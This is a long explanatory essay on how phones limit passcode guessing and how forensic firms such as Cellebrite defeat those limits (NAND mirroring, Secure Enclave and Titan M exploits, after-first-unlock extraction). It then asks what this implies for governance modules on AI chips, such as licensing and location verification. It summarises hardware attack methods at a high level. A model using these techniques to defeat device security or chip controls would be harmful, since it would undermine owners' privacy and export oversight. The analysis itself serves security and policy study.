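In 2024, Cellebrite listed fast passcode guessing for the iPhone XR, XS and 11, but not for the iPhone 12 or later. It also listed guessing for some older Google Pixels, but not for the Pixel 6 or later. The newer phones have improved separate chips that limit the number of guesses. These chips give much less protection if the phone is on and has been unlocked with the passcode since it started, because a tool can then often copy the files without the passcode.

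### Resetting the counter on an iPhone 5c

A phone that limits passcode attempts has to store a count of wrong codes. The iPhone 5c, which has no Secure Enclave, kept this count in the same flash memory as the owner's files. An attacker could copy the memory, try some codes and then restore the copy, which reset the count to its earlier value.

Several experts proposed this method, called NAND mirroring after the type of flash memory, when the FBI could not open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone 5c. FBI Director James Comey said in March 2016 that it did not work. Skorobogatov later showed that the method works in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016).

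Skorobogatov, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, removed the flash chip from a phone and attached it to a connector so that he could move it between the phone and a circuit board he had built. To avoid the one-minute wait that the phone imposed after six wrong codes, he switched the phone off, restored the chip's old contents and started again. Each round of six guesses took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take 1,667 rounds, or about 40 hours.

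A six-digit code could take more than 160,000 rounds, and flash memory survives only a few thousand rewrites. Skorobogatov therefore made working copies of the chip, so that he could restore one while the phone used another. His first copies failed because he had missed hidden areas on Apple's chip. With working copies, a round took 45 seconds, which reduced the maximum time to about 20 hours for a four-digit code and about three months for a six-digit code. The parts cost less than $100.

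Encryption did not prevent this attack because Skorobogatov did not need to decrypt the data he restored. The phone still performed every calculation with its own device key, but it could not distinguish an old copy of its memory from the current one. The blackbird attack on the Secure Enclave's memory exploited the same weakness.

Phones with a Secure Enclave can use a separate memory chip, which only the Secure Enclave can access, to keep data that nobody should be able to restore to an earlier version. In phones with A8 to A11 processors, this chip was an EEPROM, a common type of rewritable memory. Apple says it had no dedicated hardware security features. Restoring an old copy of the main flash memory would not change the EEPROM's contents, but an attacker who controlled the Secure Enclave could access them.

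### Slow and fast guessing in 2018

By 2018, two companies could guess passcodes on iPhones that had a Secure Enclave. *Breaking Deeper Into iPhone Secrets* (Katalov, 2018), a post on Elcomsoft's blog, collected what anonymous sources and leaks had revealed about their methods. Katalov did not name the companies, but one sold a device and the other a service, which fits GrayKey and Cellebrite then.

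The guessing speed depended on whether the owner had unlocked the phone since it last started. If not, each guess took about ten minutes, so trying every four-digit code would take more than two months and every six-digit code 19 years. If the owner had unlocked it, the tools could guess quickly, but apparently only up to about 300,000 times before the Secure Enclave allowed only slow guessing. A random six-digit code had about a 30% chance of being among the fast guesses.

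Katalov called these details rumours. If the limit of 300,000 was real, the companies probably did not have full control of the Secure Enclave, because full control would have let them remove that limit too. They may instead have found a mistake in how the Secure Enclave enforced the delays. Such a mistake would also explain why, according to Katalov, iOS 11.4 forced the tools back to slow guessing.

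Apple was also testing USB Restricted Mode, which stops the iPhone's port from carrying data if nobody has unlocked the phone for an hour. This makes it harder for a tool to send guesses or attack the operating system, but does not change how the Secure Enclave checks passcodes. Katalov expected someone to find a way around it.

### The leaked Cellebrite tables

More detailed evidence came from two April 2024 Cellebrite documents, one about iPhones and the other about Android phones. 404 Media, which verified the documents, reported in *Leaked Docs Show What Phones Cellebrite Can (and Can’t) Unlock* that Cellebrite gives them to customers but does not publish them.

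Cellebrite offered "Supersonic BF" for the iPhone XR and 11 on iOS 17.1 to 17.3.1, according to Candid.Technology. BF stands for brute force, which means trying possible codes until one works. In the document, Cellebrite listed the iPhone 12 and later on the same iOS versions as "Coming soon", and locked iPhones on iOS 17.4 or later as "In Research".

The company made a broader claim in a video on its website, saying that its Premium service could obtain the passcode for "nearly all of today's mobile devices", as 404 Media noted. The tables are probably more reliable than the video because paying customers would soon notice if a listed feature failed. The tables also give more information about failures, which a company has little reason to invent.

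Tables from July 2024 again included fast guessing for the iPhone XR, XS and 11, but not for newer iPhones. In *About Cellebrite AFU capabilities on latest iphones*, a forum user called Onion asked the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixels, about these tables. Onion also asked why Cellebrite listed guessing for the Pixel 3, 4 and 5 but not for the older Pixel 2.

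The developers replied that the Pixel 2 was probably easier to attack. It has a security chip from another manufacturer, NXP, and few people still used the phone, so Cellebrite had little reason to spend time on it. A missing entry in the tables does not prove that a phone is secure. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation for the iPhone 12 and later, which police encounter often.

The next Pixel table came from a Cellebrite sales call in October 2025, which someone joined, taking a screenshot and posting it online, according to 404 Media's *Someone Snuck Into a Cellebrite Microsoft Teams Call and Leaked Phone Unlocking Details*. The table covered Pixels up to the Pixel 9. *Leaker reveals which Pixels are vulnerable to Cellebrite phone hacking* reports that Cellebrite could extract data from the Pixel 6 to 9 with Google's standard software, even if the owner had not unlocked the phone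 since it last started. But Cellebrite still could not guess the phones' passcodes.

| Phone | Passcode guessing in the leaked tables | Separate chip |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR, XS, 11 | Fast guessing | First-generation Apple storage chip |
| iPhone 12 and later | Not listed in July 2024 | Second-generation Apple storage chip |
| Pixel 2 | Not listed | NXP security chip |
| Pixel 3, 4, 5 | Listed | Titan M |
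| Pixel 6 to 9 | Not possible in October 2025 | Titan M2 |

In March 2026, Cellebrite (2026) announced support for the iPhone 17 and iOS 26. "Support" can mean copying data from a phone that is already on, so the announcement does not show that Cellebrite can guess passcodes on these phones. The best public evidence about passcode guessing therefore dates from 2024 for iPhones and 2025 for Pixels.

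Many Android phones, including most cheap and mid-range models, have no separate security chip. On these phones, a trusted app called Gatekeeper checks the passcode and slows down repeated guesses. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026) explains that an attacker who takes over TrustZone can get past Gatekeeper. If the phone had a separate chip, the attacker would have to break into that as well. Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian digital rights group, considers having a separate chip the most important factor in whether a switched-off phone can resist forensic tools. 404 Media found that Cellebrite could access most of the locked Android phones in its April 2024 table.

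### Did Cellebrite control the Secure Enclave?

People who discussed the July tables online took "Supersonic" to mean about 12 guesses per second. That is close to an iPhone's maximum of 12.5 if each guess takes 80 milliseconds, the figure Apple gives. At 12 guesses per second, Cellebrite could try every six-digit code within a day.

sepOS normally makes the phone wait between wrong guesses, so Cellebrite must have found a way around those waits. The simplest explanation is that it could run its own code on the Secure Enclave of the A12 and A13, the processors in the iPhone XR, XS and 11. The speed also suggests that Cellebrite had not extracted the device key. With that key, and the random data in the storage chip, it could have moved the guessing to faster computers.

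Cellebrite might instead have exploited a mistake in the part of sepOS that counts guesses, without gaining control of the rest. A repeated reset like Skorobogatov's is less likely because restarting the phone every few guesses would take far longer than 80 milliseconds per guess. The tables list results but not methods, and the figure of 12 guesses per second comes from people interpreting them. The tables make it likely that Cellebrite had a serious attack on the Secure Enclave, but they do not prove that it could run any code it wanted there.

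The April table shows that Cellebrite could guess passcodes on iOS 17.3.1 but was still working on support for 17.4. An update cannot repair flaws in the Boot ROM, but Apple may have fixed a flaw in iOS or sepOS that Cellebrite needed. The original flaw may also have still worked, with Cellebrite only having to adapt its tool to the new version.

Another company, Magnet Forensics, had a way into phones with the same processors. Its lawsuit over usbliter8 describes a secret "zero day access capability" that it called MSG, 9to5Mac reports. The former engineer it is suing worked there from November 2023 to November 2024, when Cellebrite produced both 2024 tables. A flaw like usbliter8 could have been the first step in a longer attack on the Secure Enclave.

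According to Сизов, Magnet also argued that publication had alerted Apple and made the flaw less valuable to Magnet's customers. Even a permanent flaw is worth more to a forensic company while it is secret, because once Apple knows about the flaw, it can limit its use through updates, as it did with iOS 14.

If Cellebrite did control the Secure Enclave on the iPhone 11, the Boot Monitor in the phone's A13 processor did not prevent it. The Boot Monitor may still have worked correctly, because Cellebrite may have exploited a flaw in the genuine sepOS.

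### How Apple's counter lockboxes work

The storage chip in the iPhone XR, XS and 11 gives its random data only to the Secure Enclave it is paired with, but it does not count passcode attempts. An attacker who controls the Secure Enclave can therefore request the data and make unlimited guesses.

Apple changed this in products first released in autumn 2020 or later, including the iPhone 12. Their storage chips have counter lockboxes, each of which holds four items:

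- a salt, which is a random 128-bit number
- a 128-bit passcode verifier, used to check whether a code is correct
- the number of attempts since the last correct code
- the maximum number of attempts

When the owner sets a passcode, the Secure Enclave combines it with the device key to produce a value, *e*. It sends *e* and the maximum number of attempts to the storage chip. The storage chip creates a new salt and combines it with *e* and its own secret key, *c*, to calculate two more values:

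(*v*, *x*) = F(*e*, *c*, salt)

The chip stores *v* as the passcode verifier. It sends *x* to the Secure Enclave, which needs it for the keys to the owner's files. The lockbox does not contain *x*, so the storage chip must calculate it again each time the owner enters the passcode:

1. The Secure Enclave calculates *e* from the code that someone has entered and sends it to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip adds one to the attempt counter.
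3. If the counter is now above the maximum, the chip erases the whole lockbox.
4. Otherwise, the chip calculates *v* and *x* from *e*, its own key and the salt.
5. If *v* matches the stored verifier, the chip sends *x* to the Secure Enclave and resets the counter to zero. If *v* does not match, the Secure Enclave does not receive *x*, and the counter keeps its new value.

The chip raises the counter before it checks the code. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to cut the power after a guess failed but before the chip recorded it, and then try again.

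An attacker with complete control of the Secure Enclave can calculate *e* for every six-digit code in less than a day, but cannot tell which result is correct. Checking a result requires the salt and *c*, which are inside the storage chip. The attacker therefore has to send each guess to that chip, which counts every attempt and, on an iPhone, allows at most ten.

Copying the device key would not solve this problem, because the attacker could calculate *e* on other computers but would still need the storage chip to check it. Creating a new lockbox would not help either, because its new salt would make even the correct passcode produce a different *x*, which could not decrypt the existing files. If the attacker makes too many guesses, the chip erases the salt, and then nobody can recover the old *x*.

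To guess without limit, an attacker would have to break into the storage chip, restore its old contents or extract its secrets. The encrypted link between the two chips and the storage chip's tamper detection should make Skorobogatov's method of restoring old data much harder than it was on an iPhone 5c.

The lockboxes are a good explanation for the difference between the iPhone 11 and iPhone 12 in Cellebrite's tables, but the iPhone 12 also has a newer main processor, the A14. Apple may have fixed whatever flaw gave Cellebrite access to the Secure Enclave on the A12 and A13. The usbliter8 flaw, for example, is not exploitable on the A14.

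A better test would compare two products with the same processor but different storage chips. Apple sells such products, because those with an A12 or A13 have lockboxes only if they first came out in autumn 2020 or later. But every iPhone with either processor came out earlier, so the iPhone entries in the tables don't allow this comparison.

The GrapheneOS developers told Onion that they saw no sign that Apple had stopped attacks on the Secure Enclave itself. They thought Cellebrite could probably still break into the enclave on newer iPhones but could not get past the extra layer that limits guesses. This fits Apple's description of the lockboxes. But the developers were also working from the tables, and GrapheneOS competes with iPhones for users who care about security.

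### The 2022 attack on Google's Titan M

Separate chips have flaws too. In *Attacking Titan M with Only One Byte* (2022), Melotti, Rossi Bellom and Teuwen showed how they ran their own code on the Titan M, the security chip Google introduced with the Pixel 3.

The Titan M protects the keys that apps create through Android's StrongBox feature, helps check the phone's software at startup, and runs Weaver, a service that protects the passcode check. When the team presented its earlier work in *2021 A Titan M Odyssey* (Rossi Bellom, 2021), it knew of only one public account of a flaw in the chip. Google had said it intended to publish the chip's code but had not done so.

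The chip's operating system was small and simple. It gave every piece of data a fixed place in memory, which ruled out some common errors but also meant that an attacker always knew where to find it. It did not let programs run data as code. Its only other common defence against memory errors was a stack cookie with a fixed value.

Melotti and colleagues ran parts of the chip's software on an ordinary computer and sent it large numbers of altered requests. One of these crashed the chip's Keymaster program while it was importing a key. Keymaster took a number from the request and wrote the value 1 at that position in a list. It checked only the last eight bits of the number but used all of it, so a number too large for the list could pass the check and make Keymaster write outside the list. Apple's programmers had made a similar mistake in the code that blackbird exploits.

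The flaw let an attacker set single bytes to 1, and only at certain places in memory. The researchers needed to change only one byte, which was part of the address where the chip stored incoming requests for Keymaster. Changing it caused later requests to overwrite other data. They used this to make the chip run fragments of its own code in an order they chose, as Beniamini had done with Widevine.

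The researchers could then read any memory that the chip's own software could read, including its Boot ROM and stored secrets. They could also recover StrongBox keys, which Android stores encrypted and the Titan M decrypts when an app needs them. To do this, they had the chip use a key, then read the decrypted key from its memory. They tested this with an app they had written and used the copied key to decrypt the app's data on another computer.

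An attacker needed to send commands to the chip, either by controlling Android or by connecting to the wires between the chip and the application processor. They also needed the encrypted keys from Android's storage. The attack would not have worked on keys for which an app required the owner's authentication, because the phone encrypts those a second time with a key that depends on the passcode.

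Google could fix the flaw, CVE-2022-20233, because it was in updatable software. The researchers reported it on 2 March 2022. Two weeks later, Google's Android security team said it could not reproduce the problem or find it in the source code. The researchers then showed that they could run code on a Pixel 3's chip, and Google found the mistake by the end of April. It released a fix on 5 June and rated the flaw critical.

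Google first paid the researchers $10,000, although its published maximum for running code on the Titan M was $1 million. It raised the reward to $75,000 after they showed they could extract keys.

Melotti and colleagues did not report guessing any passcodes, but Cellebrite's July 2024 table listed passcode guessing for the Pixel 3, 4 and 5, which all have a Titan M. Cellebrite had probably found a way to defeat the chip's limit on guesses. No public evidence shows that it used the flaw Google had repaired two years earlier, and it may well have used another.

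The Pixel 6 introduced the Titan M2, and the 2025 table is good evidence that the new chip limits guesses effectively. Cellebrite could extract some data from a Pixel 6, 7, 8 or 9 before anyone had unlocked it, so it evidently had a way into the phone's main software, but it still could not guess the passcode. For the iPhone 12, by contrast, the tables don't show whether the storage chip stopped Cellebrite or Cellebrite could not reach that chip.

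### Copying data without the passcode

Forensic companies describe a locked phone as "before first unlock" (BFU) if nobody has entered the passcode since the phone started, and "after first unlock" (AFU) if someone has.

In the BFU state, the phone cannot decrypt most of the owner's files, because it needs the passcode and the secret from the separate chip to recover their keys. Some files do not depend on the passcode, which is why Cellebrite can extract some data from Pixels in this state. In the AFU state, the phone keeps most files available so that apps can work in the background. An attacker who takes over the operating system can have the phone decrypt those files without checking the passcode again, so neither the limit on guesses nor a longer passcode protects them.

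The GrapheneOS developers said that Cellebrite could get nearly all the data from an iPhone in the AFU state. The main exception was a small amount of data that apps can choose to make unavailable whenever the phone locks, and the developers said that at least one flaw sometimes exposed even this. Cellebrite could also sometimes recover the passcode itself from an iPhone in this state, and could then give the storage chip the right code on the first attempt.

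Apple tried to shorten the time that seized phones spend in the AFU state. Since iOS 18.1, released in late 2024, an iPhone restarts if nobody has unlocked it for 72 hours. The restart returns it to the BFU state, where forensic tools can extract much less data, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Police forensic tools may bypass key phone security feature* explains.

Magnet soon claimed to have a way around this. In a training video from early 2025, which 404 Media obtained, an employee presented a device called GrayKey Preserve that keeps an iPhone in the AFU state. It is also meant to stop the phone from deleting old data, such as location records and recently deleted photos. According to Slashdot's *Cops Can Bypass iPhone's Automatic Reboot To Get Into Locked Phones* (2026), Jiska Classen, who studies iPhone security at the Hasso Plattner Institute, thought Magnet had probably found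 a way to interfere with the iPhone's clock or with the tasks that make data expire, but she could not be sure from the video. The video was more than a year old when it became public in October 2026, and Apple may have changed iOS since it was made.

Some of the evidence about these tools comes from outside the companies and their documents. *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, published in June 2026 by the research group Citizen Lab, describes traces that the tools left on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, a Russian activist. A document from the Russian authorities confirmed that they had used Cellebrite on his phone. Citizen Lab also found that Russia continued to use the tools after Cellebrite had cancelled its contracts there.

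The newest leak is a confidential Cellebrite document about a product called Advanced Unlocks. Schneier (2026), in *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day*, quotes a report on the document by the blog Justin.sh. Cellebrite says the product works on iPhones in the AFU state from about 8 metres away, even when the owner has turned on Stolen Device Protection, which restricts the phone's USB port. A radio attack would not need that port.

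A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the report as singling out one of Apple's recent fixes, for a memory error in code that manages L2CAP, a part of Bluetooth. If Cellebrite used this flaw, phones with the update should be safe from this version of the attack. Advanced Unlocks would not work as described on a phone that its owner had switched off, and Cellebrite would again have to guess the passcode.

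## What phones can and cannot show about governance modules on AI chips

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips. Governments can count these chips and restrict their sale, which is much harder to do with software or data. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some into the country. A governance module is a protected part of a chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. It would let a government enforce its rules after the sale.

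Some supporters of governance modules on AI chips cite phones as evidence that the modules could work. A phone's secure hardware mainly protects the phone's owner from thieves and spies. A governance module would use largely the same parts to restrain the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and may have a state's budget.

### What a module would do

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, outlines a design in which every high-performance data-centre chip would have a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

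Proposals for such modules combine several functions:

- Location: the chip helps to prove which country it is in.
- Licensing: the chip works only while it has a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip.
- Workloads: the chip signs a statement about what it has computed, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the model or the data.

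*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes licences that work without a network connection. Each licence would cover a fixed amount of computation, which the chip would count. The paper also proposes letting a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that buyers could not combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes a similar limit on connections. It also argues that reliable location reports would help honest owners show that they had not passed their chips on.

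### Parts that phones already have

| Part | Use in a phone | Use in a governance module |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Verifies the first software to run | Verifies the firmware that applies the rules |
| Device key | Ties files to one phone | Proves which chip is answering |
| Signed firmware | Keeps out altered software | Stops the owner from removing the rules |
| Rollback protection | Blocks old versions with known flaws | Does the same, and can make updates compulsory |
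| Protected counter | Limits passcode guesses | Limits computation under one licence |
| Attestation | Shows a website that a key comes from secure hardware | Shows a regulator which chip and software are in use |

Under CNAS's design, owners would have to install updates or lose the use of the chip. This would be an improvement over most Android phones, whose makers rarely block old trusted apps. But an update could not fix a flaw in the module's own Boot ROM, just as no update could fix the blackbird flaw in iPhones.

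The usage counter on an AI chip would need as much protection as the firmware. Skorobogatov got unlimited passcode guesses on an iPhone 5c by repeatedly restoring an old copy of its memory. A chip owner who could reset the usage counter in the same way would get unlimited computation from one licence.

Wang and Oswald point out that TrustZone has no built-in remote attestation, so Android provides it through Keymaster. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has included memory encryption and isolated execution in its data-centre processors since the Hopper generation of 2022, so AI chips already have some of the parts a governance module would need. A valid attestation can still be misleading. Samsung's phones correctly certified that keys came from secure hardware, but protected those keys so badly that researchers could recover them.

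### The iPhone as a precedent

CNAS cites the iPhone, whose hardware prevents people from installing unauthorised apps, as evidence that much of the technology is already in wide use. This is a better comparison than passcode protection because the restriction applies to the phone's owner.

Owners have repeatedly broken this rule. Together, the checkm8 and usbliter8 flaws gave owners a permanent way around the signature checks on every main iPhone processor Apple introduced from 2011 to 2019. No comparable flaw is publicly known in later chips, so Apple's protection may have improved. Copy protection for video, another restriction on owners, also failed when Beniamini took over the Widevine trusted app on his own phone.

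CNAS warns that commercial products are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that companies would have to strengthen phone-style protection before governments relied on it for export controls. It estimates that the technical work would take leading companies 18 months to four years.

### How a chip could prove where it is

Location checks are the most developed of these functions. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several methods and finds those based on signal delay the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how they work:

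1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal.
2. The chip sends back a reply that proves its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the exchange took *t* milliseconds, the signal had to go there and back in that time, so:

distance ≤ 150 km × *t*

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it must be at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

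The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so cheating can only make a chip seem farther away. Ordinary network delays have the same effect, which limits the method's precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

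All this assumes that only the chip can sign its replies. If the owner of a chip in Shenzhen extracted its signing key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could use the key to answer in the chip's place. Running code on the chip without extracting the key would not be enough, because each reply would still have to travel from Shenzhen.

No publicly known attack has extracted a device key from a Secure Enclave, which is somewhat encouraging for governance modules on AI chips. Qualcomm's device key also stayed secret, but Beniamini could still copy the keys that Keymaster derived from it, because Keymaster kept them in ordinary memory. If an AI chip's firmware handled its signing key the same way, a software flaw could expose the key.

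A location check also cannot identify the people using a chip. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia without moving them.

### When the owner is the attacker

A thief usually has one phone and must not destroy the data on it. The owner of AI chips can buy many identical ones, damage some while learning how they work, and apply what they learn to the rest. The owner can also practise on chips bought legally in one country before smuggling other chips into a second country.

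The price of the chips is not much of an obstacle. If a chip costs $30,000, destroying 100 of them in a laboratory costs $3 million, which is 1% of the price of 10,000 chips.

Among phone attackers, forensic companies are the most similar to someone attacking governance modules on AI chips, because they also develop a method on some devices and then use it on others. US intelligence agencies considered taking apart the iPhone 4's processor to obtain its group key. A state that wanted to unlock thousands of AI chips would have at least as much reason to pay for such work.

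But the owner needs an attack that works on many chips. Lisovets and colleagues took about three weeks to extract and analyse the device key of one iPhone 4. Repeating this for 10,000 chips would take about 580 years at one laboratory bench, or almost six years at 100 benches, by which time better chips would be available. Ledger's attack on a MediaTek phone chip took a few minutes. At five minutes each, 10,000 chips would take about 35 days of continuous work at one bench.

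Neither attack was on an AI chip, so they are only illustrations. They suggest that giving every chip its own key is useful only if extracting a key is slow. Separate keys do not help against a software flaw that the owner can exploit on every chip over a network.

### Protecting a secret and enforcing a check

Phones protect files with a secret that an attacker needs to decrypt them. On an iPhone with counter lockboxes, for example, skipping the passcode check would not decrypt the files.

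A licence check normally doesn't protect a secret that the chip needs to run. The circuits that multiply numbers for an AI system work just as well without a licence. If an electrical fault makes the module skip the check, or an altered program always reports success, the owner can use the chip without a licence. Ledger gained control of the MediaTek chip by using a fault to make it skip a check.

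Designers could try to link the licence to something the chip needs, for example by encrypting part of its firmware so that only a valid licence can unlock it. But an owner who once had a valid licence might copy the decrypted firmware and keep using it after the licence expired. Makers of copy-protected video face the same problem, because they have to supply the film in a form that customers' devices can play.

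Location and workload reports are more like phone encryption, because a false report requires a valid signature. Stealing the key is one way to produce that signature, but an owner who takes over the module could also make it sign a false workload report without learning the key. The evidence from phones is therefore more encouraging for modules that prove a chip's identity than for modules that must stop a chip from working.

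### Advantages for the defender

Several differences between phones and AI chips favour governance modules. There are far fewer AI chips than phones, and they cost much more, so makers could afford a better enclosure for each one and regulators could keep a register of owners. CNAS says that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate, because they contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips.

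The register would have to be large, though, and it would cover only chips from companies that took part. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A rule that applied only to American companies' products would not require modules in Huawei's chips.

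Inspectors can visit data centres, but nobody inspects people's phones. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark, a realistic next step where occasional visits are possible. The marks would have to be hard to avoid, because neither Ledger's attack nor the electromagnetic measurements on the iPhone 4 required permanent changes to the phone's circuit board. Inspectors can notice that chips are missing, but chips already smuggled to a country that refuses inspectors would have to be tamper-proof, because nobody could examine them for marks.

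If someone steals a chip's key, a regulator can stop accepting that key. Apple cannot do anything comparable for an owner whose files a thief has decrypted. But the regulator first has to discover the theft, and the chip will keep computing unless a licence check stops it. If a flaw exposed the keys of every chip of one model, cancelling them all would also punish honest owners.

A module that only checks licences and signs reports could be small, which should mean fewer mistakes. But small programs have still failed on phones, as blackbird and the attack on Google's Titan M showed. They also tend to grow, as trusted OSes did, and a module that had to judge complicated claims about AI training would face similar pressure to grow.

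### Attacks on server memory in 2025

In 2025, researchers broke the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors with interposers, small circuit boards placed between the processor and its memory. These environments encrypt a customer's data so that not even the data centre's operator should be able to read it. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, used a board that cost about $50 to redirect the processor to the wrong part of DDR4 memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered an Intel attestation key with equipment costing around $1,000. Later that year, TEE.fail, by a team including researchers from the same two American universities, extended this method to newer DDR5 memory for less than $1,000. The recordings revealed keys because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address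 into the same result. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could make an unprotected server look secure, even one running AI work on Nvidia chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and Nvidia recommended controlling physical access to the servers.

That advice makes sense for a customer who trusts the data centre, but it does not help a regulator who does not trust the owner, because the owner controls access to the building. MediaTek gave Ledger a similar answer about its phone chip.

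Wang and Oswald found that most designs for protected computing on graphics processors also depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, where the software that controls the graphics processor runs. The attacks matter for governance modules because a module that relied on that environment would have the same weaknesses. A self-contained module inside the AI chip would avoid this problem. The chip's own memory is also usually in the same package, which makes fitting an interposer much harder.

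The replay protection in newer iPhones deals with part of the problem, but it only has to cover the small amount of memory the Secure Enclave needs. Servers protect far more memory, and checking all of it the same way would slow them down.

### Designs for a hostile owner

Some researchers have designed modules on the assumption that the owner will attack them. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed adding a flexHEG to AI chips. Their 2025 papers divide it into a guarantee processor, which would monitor the chip and apply the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which would protect the chip and processor from tampering. The researchers wanted the whole design to be open source so that rival countries could check it themselves. Apple made a similar choice when it published a readable sepOS for its AI servers.

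An earlier outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), requires that the owner have no practical way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. No phone discussed so far has been shown to meet that standard. The closest equivalent is Apple's counter lockbox, which erases its contents after too many wrong passcodes. If a chip were built to destroy itself, honest owners could also lose expensive hardware through an accident or a faulty sensor.

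The memo also calls for enough flexibility that decision-makers can change the rules without changing the hardware. The module would therefore run general-purpose programs. Each new program might contain a flaw, which would undercut the advantage of giving the module a small task. Fixed rules would be easier to check but might soon be out of date.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would check for authorisation separately. A fault like the one Ledger caused would then disable only one check. An earlier proposal by the same researcher would have used the security hardware that chips already have, which is quick to introduce but leaves single points of failure for a physical attacker.

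This should make physical attacks much harder. It would not help if all the blocks shared a design mistake that the owner could exploit in all of them at once, or if someone stole the key used to sign authorisations, because every block would accept authorisations signed with it.

### The argument over built-in controls

Nvidia opposed remote controls on its chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. It argued that a built-in way to disable chips would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars as well as in AI data centres. The company cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

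The company also rejected the comparison with phones. It argued that "find my phone" and remote erasure are optional software that users control, whereas owners could not remove a kill switch.

Nvidia is right about that difference, and evidence from phones supports its warning about single points of failure. Beniamini showed that a manufacturer able to sign TrustZone software could extract the keys of any phone it had made. Whoever controlled licences for AI chips would have similar power over a large part of the world's computing. A thief with the signing key could license any chip, and a failure of the renewal service could shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to approve a licence, which would protect against one dishonest or careless party but would create more ways for a renewal to fail.

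The objection is much weaker against other kinds of module. A location check that only reports a result, for example, cannot turn anything off. CNAS also opposes secret monitoring and back doors, and its proposal is mainly for data-centre chips, not chips in scanners or cars.

Buyers may still distrust a governance module. In summer 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips contain any such controls. An open design would make this denial easier to believe, but a buyer would also have to confirm that the chip matched the published design.

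### The law and the industry in December 2026

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, is much more modest than CNAS's plan. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips they export, and companies would have to report credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows location checks through inspections, company statements, or signals of the kind landmark servers use.

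Supporters say this flexibility answers the main objections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring them. The Fund also points out that inspectors could check data centres that have no internet connection, and that companies, not the government, would track the chips.

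The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

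Other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks with Nvidia's H100 chips. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, who has worked on firmware at Intel, said that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, which would probably not be much work. The article cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

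Nvidia had built its own location verification system by the end of 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes it as optional software that uses the chips' confidential computing features. The software is now called Fleet Intelligence and assesses location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

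On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a change from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to companies that refused.

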